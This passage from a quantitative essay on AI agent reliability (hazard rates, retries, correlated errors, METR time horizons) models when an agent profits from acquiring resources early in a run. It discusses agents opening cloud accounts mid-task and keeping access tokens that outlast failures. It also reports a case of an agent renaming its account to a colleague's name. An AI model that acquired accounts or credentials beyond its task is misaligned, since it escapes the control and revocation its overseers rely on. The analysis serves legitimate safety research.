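Here too, only the ratio of the two rates matters. Halving the hazard rate justifies extra steps numbering up to half the length of the task, whether the rate falls from 2% to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. In a 100-step task, taking 10 extra steps to halve a hazard rate of 1% raises the chance of success from 36.6% to 54.8%, almost exactly the same gain as from halving the work in the earlier example.

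With running reward and no fixed end, such an acquisition lengthens the agent's working life by a factor of h/h′, which replaces m in the m × S(a) rule. By the half-life rule, halving the hazard rate then justifies a delay of up to one half-life. If the run instead ends after 200 steps, halving the hazard rate justifies a delay of up to 13 steps if the rate starts at 5%, 28 steps if it starts at 1%, and only 8 steps if it starts at 0.1%. The delay is longest of the three at 1% because the least reliable agent may not survive long enough to benefit, and the most reliable one will probably reach the end anyway.

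Economists call spending of this kind self-protection. In Ehrlich and Becker's 1972 model, as the blog Healthcare Economist explains it, a person makes a costly effort that lowers the probability of a loss but not its size. Ehrlich and Becker distinguished this from self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller. Someone who cares only about the average outcome should keep adding effort as long as each further unit reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

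Effort in this model acts like a side cost, so the level of risk matters as well as the ratio. If an agent can halve its chance of failing a task at a cost equal to a tenth of the task's reward, it should do so only if the original chance is above 20%. On an all-or-nothing task without a side cost, the level cancels out because the only downside of protection is more exposure to the same risk that it reduces.

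Cuadron and Gupta's experiments show how much depends on whether a safeguard lowers the hazard rate. Their agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, yet submissions that had just passed the agent's own tests still failed the hidden ones 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence of correct work, though the experiments don't show how agents would do without testing, because nearly every submission involved some. An outside check helped more. When a message told the agents that their work had failed and gave them one chance to repair it, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain, depending on the model. They also introduced some risk, as the share of chains in which a working test later broke rose by 3 to 9 points.

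### Means that outlast a failure

An agent can also fail a task without losing what it acquired, contrary to what the argument for a discount assumes. Suppose it opens an account with a cloud provider while converting the program, and then corrupts the code beyond repair. It keeps the account until the provider closes it, so the account can still be useful in the next task.

The discount on later tasks then follows the rate at which the agent loses the account, however often it fails at the tasks themselves. Suppose an agent handles one task after another and succeeds at 60% of them. During one task it could obtain access to a better tool, which would lower its chance of success on that task by 10 points but raise it by 3 points on every later task for as long as the access lasted. If the access survives from one task to the next with probability q, its total later benefit in points is

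3 × (q + q² + q³ + …) = 3 × q/(1 − q)

If every failed task ended the access, q would be about 0.6 and the benefit would be 4.5 points, less than the cost of 10. If the access survived failures and an administrator revoked it after one task in 20, q would be 0.95 and the benefit would be 57 points. The benefit equals the cost when q is about 0.77. If failures did not end the access, obtaining it could be worth the cost even for an agent that failed nine tasks out of ten, as long as the tool helped that agent by the same 3 points.

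The agent's return has to include those later tasks, though. An agent that maximises only its reward on the present task gains nothing from keeping an account after that task ends.

What survives a failure varies greatly between systems, and even within one. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes what happens when a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops while several agents are working as a team. The helper agents disappear, along with anything they held only in working memory, but the task list stays on disk and a resumed session can pick it up. Any findings an agent had written to a file would also survive.

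Access may last longest of all, because a token that nobody revokes may have a rate of loss close to zero even when the agent holding it fails constantly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of what agents carry from one session to another, counts login tokens and permissions as part of an agent's lasting state. It found that researchers usually treat credentials as part of the configuration, and that almost no work deals with retiring a token once the authority behind it has lapsed. It also warns that permissions an agent has already used up can come back into force when the agent is restored from a saved state, because it may send slightly different requests from those it sent before, and outside services will treat them as new.

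Test environments are often designed to prevent agents from keeping what they acquire from one attempt to the next. Li and colleagues' system returns each task to the same starting state before every attempt and allows no shared database records, stored tool state or side effects, so an agent has to acquire everything again each time.

Saved work can matter as much as money or access. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrated this with two watchmakers who make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he stops to answer the telephone. Hora first builds stable assemblies of ten parts, then joins these in groups of ten, so when he is interrupted he loses only the assembly he is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as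 long per watch. According to MIT course notes, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch found that the calculation was faulty and its answer was off by a factor of two.

The standard formula for the number of attempts needed to get n successes in a row gives a ratio of about 2,000 and shows how that ratio depends on reliability. Hora assembles 111 pieces per watch, which takes 1,110 operations instead of 1,000, so his method requires 11% more work when nothing goes wrong.

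| Chance of interruption per part | Operations per watch, Tempus | Operations per watch, Hora |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 0.01% | 1,052 | 1,111 |

Hora's extra work is hugely worthwhile when interruptions are frequent, but not when there is only one per 10,000 parts. Unreliability likewise gives an agent that saves and checks its work in stages more reason to spend effort on saving progress, and that reason weakens as reliability rises.

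### Retries and parallel copies

Operators often let an agent try again after a failure, or run several copies at once and keep one that succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability P, and attempts fail independently, the chance that at least one of r attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)^r

An agent with a 1% hazard rate that gets five attempts at the 100-step task above succeeds at least once 89.8% of the time if it always starts immediately, and 98.1% of the time if it always makes the acquisition first. With a 5% hazard rate, the figures are 2.9% and 21.0%. Compared with a single attempt, five attempts reduce the benefit of the acquisition from 18 percentage points to 8 for the more reliable agent and raise it from 4 to 18 for the less reliable one. Retries therefore change the incentive to acquire much as greater reliability would.

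Restarts don't by themselves remove the discount on running reward. If an agent restarts immediately whenever it fails, but from nothing, the m × S(a) rule still applies because the agent has to repeat the acquisition after every restart.

If the acquisition survives restarts, the agent has to complete it only once. The 30-step acquisition that doubles an agent's earning rate was a bad choice within a single run at a 3% hazard rate. An agent that fails at this rate and restarts each time needs about 50 steps on average to complete 30 in a row without failing. If it then keeps the result through later failures, it makes up the lost earnings in another 50 steps.

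*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies the formula for retries to one task at a time, using the agent's success rate on that task. Applying it to an average across tasks can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half. Given its average success rate of 50%, the formula would predict 99.6% success with eight attempts, but the agent would still complete only half of the tasks.

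Real agents fall between these extremes. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models eight attempts at each of 280 chains of coding requests, and the results were far below what independent attempts at the average success rate would have produced:

| Model | One attempt, on average | At least one of eight, if independent | At least one of eight, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | over 99.9% | 83.9% |
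| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 98.1% | 60.0% |

Using different models helped less than it would have if their failures were independent. All ten models failed the same 44 chains on the first attempt, where independent failures would have produced fewer than one such chain. When two models both failed a chain, they first went wrong at the same request 45% of the time, against about 5% by chance. Li and colleagues ran 20 attempts per task and also found that failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 52% of attempts overall, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on 11% of the tasks and in none on another 11%. If every task had a 52% chance of success, either result would occur on fewer than one task in 100,000.

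Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Pooling better models may therefore help less than their individual scores suggest.

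*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation weakens a vote. If the errors of n voters have a correlation of c with one another, the vote is only as steady as a vote among n/(1 + (n − 1) × c) independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones. Measured correlations can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from one model were typically equivalent to 1.1 to 1.3 independent answers, and 30 from different models to about 1.65.

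### A million steps without an error

Where errors are close to independent, however, a system of copies can be far more reliable than any single copy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Models working alone usually go wrong within a few hundred steps.

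Their system, MAKER, split the task into single moves. Each call gave gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For every move, the system collected answers until one had appeared three more times than any other. It also discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens (pieces of words) or broke the required format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

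If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each answer has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, roughly the error rate Meyerson and colleagues measured for short answers, using a single answer per move would almost never solve the puzzle. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would succeed about 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would succeed about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost for N steps grows in proportion to N × ln N. Voting on longer stretches of work is much less efficient, because two long answers rarely match exactly, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps assigned to each agent.

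This kind of voting is an extreme case of spending effort to lower the hazard rate. With an error rate of one in 1,000 per answer, it raises the half-life from 693 steps to almost 700 million. If such a system could make acquisitions, its discount would depend on the longer half-life, so estimates based on a single agent's reliability would greatly overstate the discount. But no agent in MAKER both spends effort on an acquisition and later uses it, because each agent sees only one move. Meyerson and colleagues argue that this narrow view makes agents easier to audit and less able to collude. Any incentive to acquire would have to arise in the part of a system that plans across many steps, and in MAKER people had fixed the plan in advance.

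The errors were not perfectly independent, even in this simple puzzle. Move 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. When the system tried to repair badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would predict. Discarding suspicious answers instead reduced the number of such moves.

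In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this approach fails much sooner. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces swap places along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves are easy, but from n = 12 OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. If p is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Single-move agents with a three-vote lead solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11 (143 moves) but only 16% at n = 12 (168 moves).

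Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, which could show where a wrong move would lead. This method solved 56% of runs at n = 12. They also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a mixed group might help on this puzzle. In the coding and multiple-choice tests, by contrast, models tended to fail on the same problems.

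### Conditions for each case

| Case | Acquiring pays when | What has to hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The acquisition shortens an all-or-nothing task | a < N × (1 − 1/s) | It removes steps that could have failed, its own steps are no riskier than the work, and it has no side cost |
| The acquisition lowers the hazard rate on an all-or-nothing task | a/N < 1 − h′/h | It prevents failures that would otherwise end the run, and it has no side cost |
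| The acquired thing outlasts a failed task | Benefit per later task × q/(1 − q) exceeds the cost | Later runs can use it, and the agent's return includes those runs |
| The agent has retries or parallel copies | The acquisition raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds by more than it costs | Attempts fail for different reasons, and someone or something can pick out a success |

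## Whether errors compound within a long run

Most of the calculations so far use the same chance of failure at every step. A real agent might make more mistakes as a run goes on, or make its worst mistakes near the start, and it might repair some of them. Each possibility affects how likely the agent is to reach the later part of a run, where an early acquisition becomes useful.

### The exponential argument against language models

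The constant-hazard model became well known in AI as an argument that language models could not produce long, correct answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in March 2023 and again in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). A language model writes one token at a time and reads each token back before choosing the next. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

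(1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He was still arguing this in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

As with an agent's steps, the formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely throughout, and that the model never repairs one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

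*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models routinely write several coherent pages, which would be almost impossible if each token had a 1% chance of ruining the text. It argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens, while grammar and context make the rest nearly certain. Suppose 10 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% risk of error, and the others each have a risk of one in 100,000. The answer is correct about 90% of the time, whereas a 1% risk at every token would make it correct about 0.004% of the time. If errors are distributed similarly across an agent's steps, 30 routine steps spent on an acquisition may add very little risk, while one difficult decision may add a lot.

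Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but proposes testing it against a model in which a system that goes off track can recover. If the system has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance at each step of returning, the probability that it is on track at step 100 is 95%, compared with 37% without recovery. It stays at 95% however long the run gets.

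### Accuracy over the course of a run

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the first assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They marked a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

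Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to get through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so e was not constant.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories. When the history contained no errors, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more mistakes the models made at that turn, and larger models were just as susceptible as smaller ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

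Self-conditioning did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. In a test of the longest list of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Assuming a constant error rate, that is about one mistake per 10,000 words for GPT-5. Most current agents use models that reason before acting, so self-conditioning may affect them less than the models in the main experiment, although the evidence for this comes from one model family on an artificial task.

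*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also reports a decline within runs. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances or following a hidden chain of links with tool calls. In long runs, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard rate, but the hazard rate concerns only runs that are still going well. The averages include runs that had already gone wrong, and in some of the tasks one bad step spoils every later one, so average accuracy can fall while the hazard rate stays constant. A constant hazard rate produces a geometric curve, which fitted success better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

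In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. On the chain-following task, for example, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with chains of two and four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with 16. If the hazard rate were constant, success at 16 links would be 76%. All the success rates on this task are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each, but that is still enough to rule out chance for so large a drop. Mittal's projections to longer tasks are less useful, because they don't follow from the paper's own formula. At the paper's average reliability of 0.61 per step, the formula gives a 2% success rate for an eight-step task, but the paper reports 42%.

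Sinha and colleagues found that removing an agent's history reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason. But Mittal found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, perhaps because the agents lost earlier reasoning they still needed.

### Success on longer tasks

Comparing tasks of different lengths is a less direct test, because longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, in 23,392 runs. Average success with a standard agent set-up fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 51% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. It was 52% on tasks of two hours or more.

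Khanal and colleagues argue that some models declined faster than compounding predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the short tasks. Treating a long task as four short ones in a row, they predicted that it would succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the long tasks, but it succeeded on 22%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12% of medium tasks, where they predicted 29%. They attribute the faster decline to correlated errors, because an agent that forms a wrong idea tends to stick with it.

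The result depends heavily on that factor of four. The long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and counting a long task as six short ones lowers the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, slightly below its actual success rate. Even with a factor of four, the three strongest models did better than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded on 85% of long tasks, against a prediction of 74%. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models, and Sinha and colleagues saw self-conditioning in models running without reasoning.

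In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) varied the length of tasks by adding subtasks to existing ones. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models to browse the web, operate a computer, query databases and control a simulated robot. Success held up or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on the web and much later for operating systems and databases. A constant hazard rate produces no such drop. But adding subtasks also makes a task harder to plan, so an agent might fail on the longer versions even if it didn't get worse during a run. Planning errors were among the main causes of failure, and they often arose early and spread through later actions.

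Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a mechanism that could make accuracy drop suddenly. They suggest that small errors build up in a model's attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token matters, and that the output goes wrong only once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy closely matched the results of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on several long, repetitive tasks, with some exceptions.

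Running an agent on the same task more than once provides another test. If the hazard rate is constant and the same for both tasks, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the second hour of the long task is riskier than the first, so the agent is more likely to complete the short task twice. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, applied this reasoning to METR's public data and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. Zhao also proves that METR's success curves, from which other analysts had inferred falling hazard rates, can't show this on their own.

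In the older of METR's two data releases, the repeated runs suggested a rising hazard rate for the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5. The results from the newer release were less clear, and none of its ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. If the difficulty of tasks for agents rises faster than the time people need to do them, repeated runs would show the same pattern even if the hazard rate within each run were constant. Zhao suggests testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

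Most of the models in these experiments are weaker than the best models now available. The proprietary models Mittal tested were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5 is at least a generation behind the GPT-6 models in more recent tests.

### Repair and early derailment

Those recent tests are mostly about repair, the subject of LeCun's second assumption. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents operating a desktop computer in the OSWorld benchmark repaired 659 of 1,202 errors, or 55%, within the same run. The typical repair took two steps. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, repaired only 19% of its faulty steps on two sets of tool-use tasks.

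Repaired errors don't count towards the hazard rate, so repair lowers the discount. If an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps and every unrepaired error is fatal, its half-life is 69 steps with no repair, 85 if it repairs 19% of errors, and 153 if it repairs 55%.

Whether an agent recovers also depends on the kind of error. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tested nine models on 224 business-software tasks. Agents recovered from up to about half of the errors in which a command failed to run, perhaps because an error message showed them what was wrong. But no run succeeded after the agent chose the wrong software function, and agents that left out part of a task never recovered.

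Even recent models have trouble recovering fully from errors partway through a task. In *SecondChance* (2026), the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of attempts on its own and in 27% when it received a repair plan. Complete recovery is a stricter standard than correcting small errors along the way. Its rate also understates how often an agent can still finish its task, because an agent can succeed without repairing the error. In one group of tasks, 40 of the 84 successful attempts left the original error in place.

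Failures that agents don't repair often begin early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

They then used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs, nearly all by two older multi-agent systems. The median fatal error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven. If every step carried the same risk and failed runs were as long as successful ones, a median this early would imply that only about 2% of all runs succeeded. This suggests that the risk was concentrated near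 the start. But an agent may continue for a long time after going wrong, as the one waiting for Alex Turner did, which makes the error look earlier in the task than it was. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

*The Horizon Gap* concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model but that the evidence doesn't confirm it as a law. The survey points to a split between runs that go well and runs that derail completely, rather than a gentler decline. In Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a destructive loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model running out of room for its history.

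### What each pattern does to an early acquisition

As in the earlier example, an agent earns one point per step in a 200-step run and can spend the first 30 steps doubling its earning rate, but this time there is no deduction.

| Chance of failing per step | Points from starting at once | Points from acquiring first | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% throughout | 86 | 120 | 34 |
| 1% for 50 steps, then 2% | 67 | 83 | 16 |
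| 1% for 50 steps, then 0.1% | 123 | 195 | 72 |
| 0.5% for 100 steps, then 1.5% | 109 | 163 | 54 |
| 1.5% for 100 steps, then 0.5% | 68 | 89 | 21 |

The agents in the first three rows are equally reliable for 50 steps. If the risk per step then doubles, the gain from the acquisition is less than half what it would be if the risk stayed at 1%. The latest rewards are reduced the most, because the chance of reaching step 60 falls only from 55% to 49%, while the chance of reaching step 200 falls from 13% to 3%. If the risk is instead high at the start and low afterward, the gain is more than twice what it would be at a constant 1%.

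The last two agents have the same 13% chance of reaching step 200 as the first, and here the rising hazard rate makes the acquisition more valuable. An agent with a low risk at the start is more likely to complete the acquisition and has longer to use it before the risk rises. If the risk rises later in a run, someone who estimates the hazard rate from short runs will therefore overvalue early acquisition, while someone who estimates it from the share of long runs that finish will undervalue it.

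The pattern also affects acquisitions that come later in a run. Suppose the agents in the first three rows have reached step 50 and can make a free acquisition that doubles their earning rate. The longest delay worth accepting is 49 steps for the agent whose risk stays at 1%, 31 for the one whose risk doubles, and 72 for the one that is past the dangerous stretch.

On an all-or-nothing task, a rising hazard rate can strengthen the case for acquiring first. In the earlier example, a 10-step acquisition cut a 100-step task to 60 steps and, at a constant 1% risk per step, raised the chance of success from 37% to 55%. If the risk is 0.5% for the first 50 steps of the run and 1.5% afterwards, the acquisition raises the chance from 37% to 67%, because it removes the riskiest steps. With those two rates reversed, the chance rises only to 45%. This assumes that the risk depends on how long the run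 has lasted, as it would if a long history caused the errors. The assumption fails if the risk rises because the hardest part of the work comes last, since the agent still has to do that part.

Self-conditioning is a further reason against early acquisition, since an agent that makes several mistakes while acquiring something may then work less reliably. Suppose the agent earns reward throughout a run with no fixed end, and those mistakes raise its hazard rate from 1% to 1.2% per step for the rest of the run. Doubling its earning rate then justifies a delay of up to 50 steps instead of 69.

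Early derailment also affects which safeguards are worth acquiring. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the error was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so an agent restored to a saved state would probably have repeated it. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that a backup would have been enough in 35 runs, and that an independent checker that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70. They did not rerun the agents with either safeguard.

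## What the 50% and 80% horizons say about the discount

Few researchers have tracked agents step by step through long runs, so METR's 50% and 80% time horizons are the closest thing to a published survival curve for most models. Both horizons come from one fitted curve, and treating it as a survival curve gives a rough estimate of how much larger a delayed benefit must be to justify the wait.

### Two horizons from one curve

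An agent typically attempts each of METR's roughly 230 tasks eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is

1 / (1 + (t/h_a)^β)

as Alexander Barry explains in a March 2026 note for METR on its modelling choices. Here h_a is the agent's 50% horizon. It is a length of time, not a hazard rate, despite the letter. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

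METR fits each agent separately, choosing the h_a and β that make its recorded passes and failures most likely. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with only one. To get confidence intervals, it repeats the fit on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts.

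Solving the formula for task length gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h_a × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is h_a. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h_a × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, half of it if β is 2, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. Once the 50% horizon is known, the 80% horizon adds only information about the slope, β.

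### How much larger a delayed benefit has to be

Suppose an agent's success rate at length t is also its chance of surviving to t. By the m × S(a) rule, a benefit delayed by the 80% horizon must then be at least 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as large as what the agent could have had at once. A benefit delayed by the 50% horizon must be twice as large. For any other delay, METR's formula gives the required multiple as

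1 + (t/h_a)^β

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which implies a β of 0.81. At these values, a five-minute delay would require the benefit to be 7% larger, and an eight-hour delay would require it to be almost four times as large.

These minutes measure how long a person would need, not how long the agent runs. The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to fail at an acquisition as at one of METR's tasks of the same length, which may be far from true. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If that gap applied to GPT-5, its 50% horizon for clicking through a cloud provider's sign-up pages would be one to four minutes. It might then fail more often at opening an account than at a programming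 task that takes a person an hour.

### A constant or a falling hazard rate

Toby Ord's half-life paper offered a simpler curve, in which the hazard rate is constant, so the 50% horizon alone would determine the discount for every delay. The 80% horizon is then ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

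Ord checked this against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% and 80% horizons of 59 and 15 minutes have a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. Across six agents, his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's, with one parameter fewer. It fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicted 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

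In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with length:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape parameter k determines whether the hazard rate rises or falls. It falls when k is below 1, and Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model. These estimates changed Ord's mind in February, as he writes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. He put k at about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for humans.

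The value of k makes a large difference on long tasks. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the success rate would be 0.1% with a constant hazard rate, 6% with a k of 0.6 and 20% with a k of 0.37. The order reverses on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon with a constant hazard rate, 15% with a k of 0.6 and 5% with a k of 0.37.

Two published horizons are enough for a rough estimate of k. On a Weibull curve the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/k), so

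k = ln(0.322) / ln(80% horizon / 50% horizon)

For GPT-5 this is ln(0.322)/ln(25/137), or about 0.67. With a constant hazard rate and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes instead of 25.

For GPT-5, the table shows how much larger a delayed payoff would have to be than an immediate one under each curve. All three curves pass through GPT-5's 50% horizon, and the last two also pass through its 80% horizon.

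| Delay, in human working time | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.67 | METR's curve, β = 0.81 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 25 minutes | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 137 minutes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 hours | 11 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 24 hours | 1,460 | 28 | 7.8 |

Both of the other curves discount short delays more than a constant hazard rate does, and long delays much less. An acquisition that improves the agent's prospects by 5% is worth a five-minute delay under a constant hazard rate, but not under the other two curves. An acquisition that takes a day and multiplies the payoff by 30 is far from worthwhile under a constant hazard rate, but worthwhile under the other two.

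### Easy and hard tasks

A falling hazard rate across METR's tasks need not mean that any single run gets safer as it goes on. Suppose that, at every length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent's hazard rate is constant within each kind, with a half-life of ten hours on easy tasks and ten minutes on hard ones. It succeeds on 74.4% of tasks at ten minutes, 61.4% at 20 minutes, 47.4% at one hour and 46.5% at 70 minutes.

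Treating these success rates as a single survival curve implies that 26% of runs fail in the first ten minutes, 18% of the remainder in the next ten, and 2% in the ten minutes after the first hour. The failure rate falls because the agent has failed almost all the hard tasks by then, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is 7.2 minutes and its 50% horizon is 43.5 minutes, so the two-horizon formula gives a k of 0.63. That is close to the figure Ord reported, even though no task in the example has a falling hazard rate.

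Real agents show this kind of split. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, it would be expected to succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent and success had depended only on task length.

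Ord mentioned the problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Zhao has since made it precise. Any curve of METR's form with a β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, but it could also come from tasks whose hazard rates rise or fall during each run. The β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. Repeated runs gave very different estimates for GPT-5, with k above 3 in METR's older data release and just over 2 in the newer one, though these estimates rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

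The discount depends on whether the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones. In the example with both kinds, an agent that can't tell should accept a delay of 43.5 minutes only if the acquisition at least doubles the payoff. An agent that knows the task is easy should accept the same delay for a gain of just over 5%, and one that knows the task is hard should require 20 times the payoff. If the task is impossible, an acquisition is worthwhile only if it makes the task possible. The horizon therefore suits an agent that knows how long its task would take a person but nothing else about how hard it is.

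### Uncertainty about the hazard rate

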